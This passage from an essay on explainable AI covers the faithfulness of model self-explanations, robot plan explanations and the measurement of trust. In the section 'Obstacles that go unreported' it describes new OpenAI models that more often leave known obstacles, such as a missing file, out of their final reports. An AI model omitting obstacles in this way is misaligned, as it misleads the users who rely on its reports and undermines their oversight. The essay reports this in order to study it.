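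Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, because it produces them in the same way as any other text, without access to the calculations behind the answer. They slightly overstate the lack of access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work by Lindsey in which a model could sometimes identify a pattern that researchers had planted in its activations. But such reports are of little use to people who can't tell which ones are accurate.

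Another of their reasons is that a model may decide differently when it has to explain its decision at the same time, so the explanation may not apply to the decisions it makes when nobody asks for one.

Faithfulness is also hard to test. A common method is to delete the words that an explanation names as important and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may answer the same question differently on two attempts, or change its answer because a comma was removed. It may also still call a review positive after researchers have removed every positive word, though they concede that the explanation may be unfaithful in that case. The odd-number experiment largely avoids these problems because the researchers planted the cause themselves and compared many answers with and without it. Users can't make that comparison when they don't know what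 the cause might be.

Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether self-explanations are actionable, meaning they help people make better decisions. A medical program could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This is a good use of a language model because the doctor can check each point against the patient's results, so she doesn't need to know whether the program would have weighed the points as she does. The small experiment by Palod and colleagues offers some support for this approach, since participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

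Actionability is less useful to someone like the loan applicant who was told that her credit history was too short when the real reason was her postcode. She may spend a year building up a credit history and get refused again. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Actionability therefore helps only people who can judge the argument for themselves, and anyone who needs to know what the program did still needs the explanation to be tested for faithfulness.

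They also suggest having language models put technical explanations from other methods into plain words. That would help users who can't read a heat map or a table of weights. The model could add causes or leave some out, so they recommend separately checking its wording against the technical result.

### Obstacles that go unreported

Self-explanations matter more when a model works alone for hours and the user reads only its final report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two new models that scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calls these "known obstacles", so the models had found the problems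 and left them out.

Suppose a manager asks one of these models to combine sales figures from three regional files, and the third file is missing. The model adds up the other two and describes how it did so without mentioning the third. Every sentence in its report could be true, and the manager would still believe the total covered all three regions. She could catch a false statement by checking it, but she wouldn't know to check for an omission unless she already suspected that something was missing.

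This problem looks easier to fix than an unreadable network. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A model can report a missing file in one sentence, and the user can understand it without knowing how neural networks work.

### What people take from the reasoning they read

Most people who read a model's reasoning want to know whether its answer is right. The participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment seem to have read it for that purpose. The full reasoning led them to accept more of the correct answers, but they reported that it did little to help them understand how the model had reached those answers.

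Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, who found that people often consider a language model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. Participants in an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues reacted similarly to written arguments for wrong law school answers.

### A proof that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check what readers can't. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean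 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Every step of the proof can be inspected and is certainly correct. But at five seconds per line, eight hours every day, a person would need about eight years to read the first version and about two weeks to read the second. The second version is more than 200 times shorter and proves the same theorem, so the lines that were cut were unnecessary for the proof.

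Even someone who read all 76,000 lines might not understand why the theorem holds. A reader can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without seeing which few ideas make the proof work. A mathematician who understood the proof could explain those ideas to a colleague, or say where the proof would fail if an assumption changed, but checking the lines doesn't require either ability.

People can still have good reason to trust the result. Lean checks every step of the proof, so they only need to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which is much less work than following the proof. Rozario and Čevora's advice to rely on testing instead of explanation therefore works unusually well here. No comparable program can certify that a diagnosis is right or that a refusal of credit was fair.

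The proof justifies the theorem whether or not it faithfully records how Claude found it. Someone who wanted to know how Claude arrived at the key ideas would learn little from the Lean files, because a finished proof doesn't include the failed attempts or the reasons for trying one approach before another.

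## How can explanations lose less, and how can this be tested?

A mathematician who already knows most of the ideas behind a proof may need only one more to understand it. Likewise, if designers of robots and software can find out what a user doesn't know, they can make explanations that lose less without being longer.

### Correcting the user's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a robot can explain its plan by correcting the user's picture of the task. The robot plans with a model that contains facts about its surroundings, its goal, and what each action requires, changes and uses in time or other resources. The user has a mental model of the same things, which may be out of date. If the robot's plan is the most efficient one in its own model but not in the user's, it looks like a mistake. Model reconciliation means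 finding the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the most efficient there too.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse expects it to take the lift, which takes 8 minutes, but it goes up the ramp, which takes 12. The robot's model includes four facts that hers lacks, but only the first affects the choice of route: the lift is broken, a storeroom has moved, the robot has a new battery, and the pharmacy closes later on Fridays.

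| Route | Robot's model | Nurse's model | Nurse's model after "the lift is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Impossible | 8 minutes | Impossible |
| Ramp | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

In symbols, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the best plan in that model. An explanation E is complete if it changes the nurse's model H so that:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

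Before the explanation, the ramp takes 12 minutes and her best plan takes 8. Afterwards both take 12, so one fact is enough. She still doesn't know about the storeroom, but she doesn't need to know about it to understand the route.

In computer tests on block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, two or three corrections made up a complete explanation. Finding them took between 48 seconds and almost two hours, depending on the problem, compared with 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways.

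Every correction has to match the robot's own model. Otherwise "the ramp takes five minutes" would count as an explanation, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot without this restriction could deceive people. But the restriction doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. If an engineer repaired the lift an hour ago and nobody updated the robot, the nurse should be correcting the robot. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which users can correct the system or suggest different actions.

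### Does it work on people?

A year later, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In it, 27 people played the commander of a rescue robot in a damaged building. Their maps were out of date because rubble had blocked some paths and others had opened. For each of 12 plans, players judged whether it was the best one available or merely one that would work. They could ask for an explanation, which corrected their map. They won points for right answers, lost points for wrong ones, and gave up a few points for each explanation.

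Players who asked for explanations mostly judged the plans correctly. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating, since some of the plans weren't the best available. But the study had no comparison group that judged the same plans without explanations. The robot's map was also always right, and the software had each player's exact map.

Another 22 people had to explain plans to a teammate with a faulty map. Those who only had to show that the plan was correct and the best available usually marked every difference between the maps. When the researchers also asked for as little information as possible, most people marked only the smallest set of differences that fully explained the plan. People seem to find such minimal explanations natural only when asked to be brief, at least on maps with few differences.

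A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the user expects. In the rescue game, this meant using much less efficient plans. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The average cost rose to 8.5 for plans that needed one correction and 16 for plans that needed none. Even then, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they couldn't easily see that a plan was the best one on their own map.

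### When the robot misjudges what the user knows

A real hospital robot can't look up what the nurse believes. Suppose it wrongly assumes that she doesn't know about a 10-minute route over a footbridge, which has a step the robot can't climb. When the robot reports that the lift is broken, the bridge becomes the best route in her model. The explanation helps a little, because the ramp looks two minutes too slow to her instead of four. But she may now suspect that the robot has a fault or that the broken lift is only an excuse.

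The robot can also assume that she doesn't know something when she does. If she put the "out of order" sign on the lift herself, she learns nothing from being told that it is out of order, however true and clear the explanation is. The method also assumes that users plan as well as the robot does, which is reasonable for three routes but not for a round of forty deliveries. With that many deliveries, she may know every relevant fact and still not see that the plan is best.

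A robot can deal with this uncertainty by choosing an explanation that works for several possible users, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. "The lift is broken and I can't climb the step on the bridge" works whether or not the nurse knows about the bridge, but the part about the bridge is unnecessary for a nurse who doesn't. To work for many possible users, the explanation would have to include most of what the robot knows.

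The robot can also infer what a user believes from the question they ask. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, because the user would have to describe all of it. In the paper's method, a language model compares the user's question with the robot's data and predicts where the user's mental model differs from the robot's. If the nurse asks "Why didn't you use the bridge?", she evidently knows about the bridge and thinks the robot can cross it. If she only asks "Why are you late?", the robot can infer much less about what she believes.

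A correct explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. The smallest explanation for why it tucks in its arm is that it has to do so before moving. But if the user later learns that the robot also has to crouch, and doesn't know that tucking in the arm makes it do so, the plan seems to lack a step. A longer explanation that included both facts would have stayed valid. In the block-stacking tests, explanations that stay valid needed three to five corrections instead of two or three. The extra length is probably worth it for a nurse who works with the robot every day, but not for a visitor who meets it once.

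Several explanations may also tie for smallest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of them more than others, even when the theory treats them as equivalent. Counting corrections therefore isn't enough to choose which explanation to give.

### Explaining in stages

If a designer can't tell how much a user wants to know, the user can decide. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at this idea after a test with unexpected results. They built a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only an overall rating on a meter. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Both added up weights for individual words, using the same simple formula.

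Before using the program, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate than the one with a plain meter. After they had written about an emotional experience with each, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 the plain meter. About a quarter of those who preferred the meter thought it took the context of their writing into account, which neither version did. The colours also exposed mistakes. One person expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant.

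Springer and Whittaker propose showing the overall rating first and adding detail each time the user asks for it. One click would show a sentence about how the program works, and another would show the few words that mattered most. Further clicks would show the remaining words and how the researchers had collected the data. In follow-up interviews with 12 students, one who had already opened the coloured words tried to click the button again and was disappointed to find nothing more.

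Springer and Whittaker haven't tested this layered design, so it is unclear whether people would understand more with it or just complain less. Its main weakness is that users who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to click for more detail. Springer and Whittaker also suggest that people may benefit at first from simple feedback that hides possible errors. That does little harm in a program that rates diary entries, but it could be dangerous with a hospital robot. The robot's first screen should show anything that would change what the nurse does next, such as a situation in which the robot fails to stop for people.

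The order of the facts matters too. In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019), Zhang and Zakershahrak describe two friends planning a shopping trip. One says that her car is ready and the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. All of this is true, but her friend has been looking forward to a trip that can't happen. If she had mentioned the holiday first, they could have switched to a walk in the park, and the car and the weather would have been good news.

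Zhang and Zakershahrak assume that a fact takes more effort to absorb if it changes the listener's plans more. In one version of their method, the effort of an explanation is:

Σ (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)²

Here cᵢ is the cost of the listener's best plan after the i-th fact. Squaring makes one big change count for more than several small ones. Suppose the nurse who knows about the bridge must learn about both the lift and the step. If she hears about the lift first, her best route goes from 8 minutes to 10 and then 12, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. If she hears about the step first, her best route stays at 8 minutes and then jumps to 12, which gives 0 + 16 = 16. The robot should therefore start with the lift.

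In computer tests with a planetary rover, this method reduced the average effort score from 97 to 83 on one problem, compared with finding the shortest explanation. On another problem it made almost no difference (33.9 and 33.5). It took about five times as long. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether a lower score makes an explanation easier to follow.

### Answering the contrast the user has in mind

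A question such as "why not the bridge?" narrows down what the robot has to explain. Winikoff's software had to guess which alternative people had in mind, and sometimes guessed badly. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that lets users supply the alternative themselves, so the robot doesn't have to guess what they believe. The planner treats the question as an extra rule and makes a new plan that obeys it. If the nurse asks about the bridge, the robot might work out that this route would take 25 minutes, because a porter would have to come and lift the robot over the step. She can then compare that with the original plan's 12 minutes.

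She can also object. If workmen replaced the step with a slope last week, she can see that the 25 minutes is wrong and that the robot's map has an error. In the 2018 rescue study, some people explained plans by comparing them with specific alternatives without being told to, which suggests that people find this way of explaining natural. This doesn't show whether the comparisons helped listeners understand.

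### Explaining in conversation

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that answers a series of questions about a driverless car. In one example, a passenger asks why the car changed lanes after another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed down.

CEMA rewinds a simulation to a moment before the lane change, then runs it forward 100 times with the other vehicles behaving in different but plausible ways. The car changes lanes in some runs and not in others. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the results of the runs with and without it, and the biggest difference is that the car arrives sooner when it changes lanes. To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA looks for behaviour by other vehicles that tends to occur in the same runs. Suppose the vehicle in front brakes in 50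 runs, and the car changes lanes in 45 of those but only 5 of the other 50. Braking would rank high as a cause. A van behind the car would rank near the bottom if it made no difference to how often the car changed lanes.

The passenger first learns that changing lanes saves time. If she asks why, she learns that the vehicle ahead is slower, and if she asks again, that it is about to turn right. When the researchers increased this example to 20 vehicles, CEMA still found the most important causes. Because the simulations use the car's own planning software, the answers are more likely to be faithful than sentences from a separate chatbot. The answers would still mislead if the simulated drivers behaved differently from real ones.

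To test CEMA's explanations, the researchers had 54 people watch animations of the car and explain its behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. CEMA's scored 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the raters answered questions about trust before they saw any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the group asked afterwards.

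It isn't clear how much of that increase is due to CEMA. For each driving scene, participants rated ten explanations drawn from a set of 30. CEMA had produced only five of the 30, so participants mostly read explanations written by other people. Trust also stayed low. Several participants wanted the car to drive more cautiously, which a better explanation of a risky manoeuvre can't achieve.

The study didn't test whether people could predict the car's behaviour or recognise a mistake. Participants also didn't converse with CEMA, because the researchers translated the questions into code by hand. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges that CEMA doesn't yet handle ordinary language or calibrate trust. He wants to add a language model that tracks whether a user trusts the system too much or too little.

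People may rely too much on an AI even when they can question its explanations. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with assistants that people could question. The 306 participants made decisions about loan applications with help from an AI (*Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, 2025). Those who could ask questions understood the AI better and trusted it more. But people relied on it too much with either kind of explanation, and a version of the assistant that used a language model made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that both kinds gave people the illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they thought they understood the AI better than they did.

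Conversation therefore seems to help people understand a system without helping them notice when it is wrong. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* proposes using language models instead as devil's advocates that challenge an AI's explanation. In a bank, such a model might point out that the stated reason for refusing a loan also applies to many customers who repaid theirs.

### Five ways to measure whether an explanation arrived

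The trial found better understanding and worse reliance in the same people, so what researchers measure can decide whether an explanation looks like a success. For the hospital robot, they could use any of these measures:

| Measure | What researchers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask the nurse how good the explanation was | Whether she learned anything true |
| Self-rated understanding | Ask how well she understands the choice of route | Whether she is overconfident |
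| Prediction | Ask which way the robot will go once the lift works again | Whether she would use this knowledge on a busy shift |
| Spotting errors | Give the robot an outdated map and see whether she notices | Whether she also objects to good routes |
| Selective reliance | Let her approve or change a mixture of good and bad routes | Why she made the wrong choice |

Prediction seems a good compromise because it has right answers and is easy to test online. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether prediction results carry over to real decisions. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answers either with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients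 it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for actual use of the AI. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with help from the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
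| Trust when judging meals (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction task would conclude that people trust the photographs more and perform equally well with either explanation. A designer who had people judge meals and then asked which AI they trusted would choose the ingredients. But people shown the ingredients were much worse at overruling the AI when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

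They think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision, but can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer when judging a meal. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred the photographs, as most people did in the prediction task. Thinking aloud seems to have made them pay more attention, so users may be more careful than usual when a researcher sits next to them.

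Prediction tests are still useful when people need to know what a system will do next. A nurse who shares a corridor with a robot, for example, needs to know whether it will stop. But a prediction test is the wrong one for someone whose job is to approve or reject what a system recommends.

### How satisfaction can rise while error detection falls

Suppose the hospital tries two kinds of explanation on 100 routes. One kind lists the facts behind the route and when the robot last checked them. The other is a friendly sentence saying that the robot has chosen the best route for the patients. Eighty routes are good, and 20 are bad because the robot's map is out of date. Nurses approve or change each route.

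| Result | Facts with dates | Friendly sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Good routes approved | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Bad routes caught | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 80 | 82 |

The friendly sentence scores higher on satisfaction. It also scores higher on total accuracy, because most routes are good and nurses who approve nearly everything are usually right. But nurses who see it catch only half as many bad routes as those who see the facts with dates. If a missed bad route wastes ten minutes and an unnecessary change wastes one, the facts with dates lead to 92 lost minutes (8 × 10 + 12 × 1) and the friendly sentence to 144 (14 × 10 + 4 × 1).

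We can measure how well nurses tell good routes from bad ones by comparing how often they approve each. With the facts, they approve 85% of good routes and 40% of bad ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. With the friendly sentence, they approve 95% and 70%, a gap of only 25 points. A designer who measured only how often nurses accepted the robot's advice would see an improvement from 76% to 90%.

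### What a test of trust needs

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) criticises most studies of trust for asking people to rate their own trust, because these ratings often don't match what people do. It also points out that the researchers usually don't know whether people ought to trust the system. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds that researchers often fail to separate trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour, which may be one reason why studies of transparency disagree.

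Miller's solution is to vary how trustworthy the system is. Researchers can make a worse copy of a program by adding random errors to its answers. Participants watch both versions work, with or without explanations, and then choose which one to rely on for new tasks before seeing its answers. If the explanations are good, participants who had them should choose the better program more often. Alternatively, each participant sees only one program and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone. Participants also need something to lose, such as a bonus or points in a game, because otherwise relying on the program doesn't require trust.

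The 2018 rescue game meets some of these conditions. Players could lose points, and the plans differed in quality. But the players never had to decide whether to let the robot act for them. The CEMA study meets fewer, since it relied on ratings and didn't include a worse version of the car.

Miller also discusses a trust score by Schmidt and Biessmann that uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The score divides the information that a person's answers share with the AI's answers by the information they share with the correct answers. A score above 1 is meant to show too much trust and a score below 1 too little. Miller objects that this measures agreement rather than reliance, since people may reach the same answer as the AI on their own. Another problem is that mutual information doesn't distinguish agreement from opposition. On yes-or-no questions,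 someone who always gave the opposite of the AI's answer would share as much information with it as someone who always copied it.

Small bonuses can't reproduce the risk of an operation or a car crash, and Miller warns against drawing conclusions about such cases from laboratory games. He also believes that field studies can't truly measure the effect of explanations on trust unless researchers can vary how trustworthy the system is. This seems too strict, because a hospital's robot will sometimes choose a bad route on its own, and researchers can identify those routes from the delivery times. If the hospital introduces explanations on half of its wards, it can compare how often nurses with and without explanations change good and bad routes. The comparison would be less tidy than an experiment, because the bad routes may also be the hardest to recognise, but the nurses would be doing their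 normal work, with real patients waiting for the medicine.
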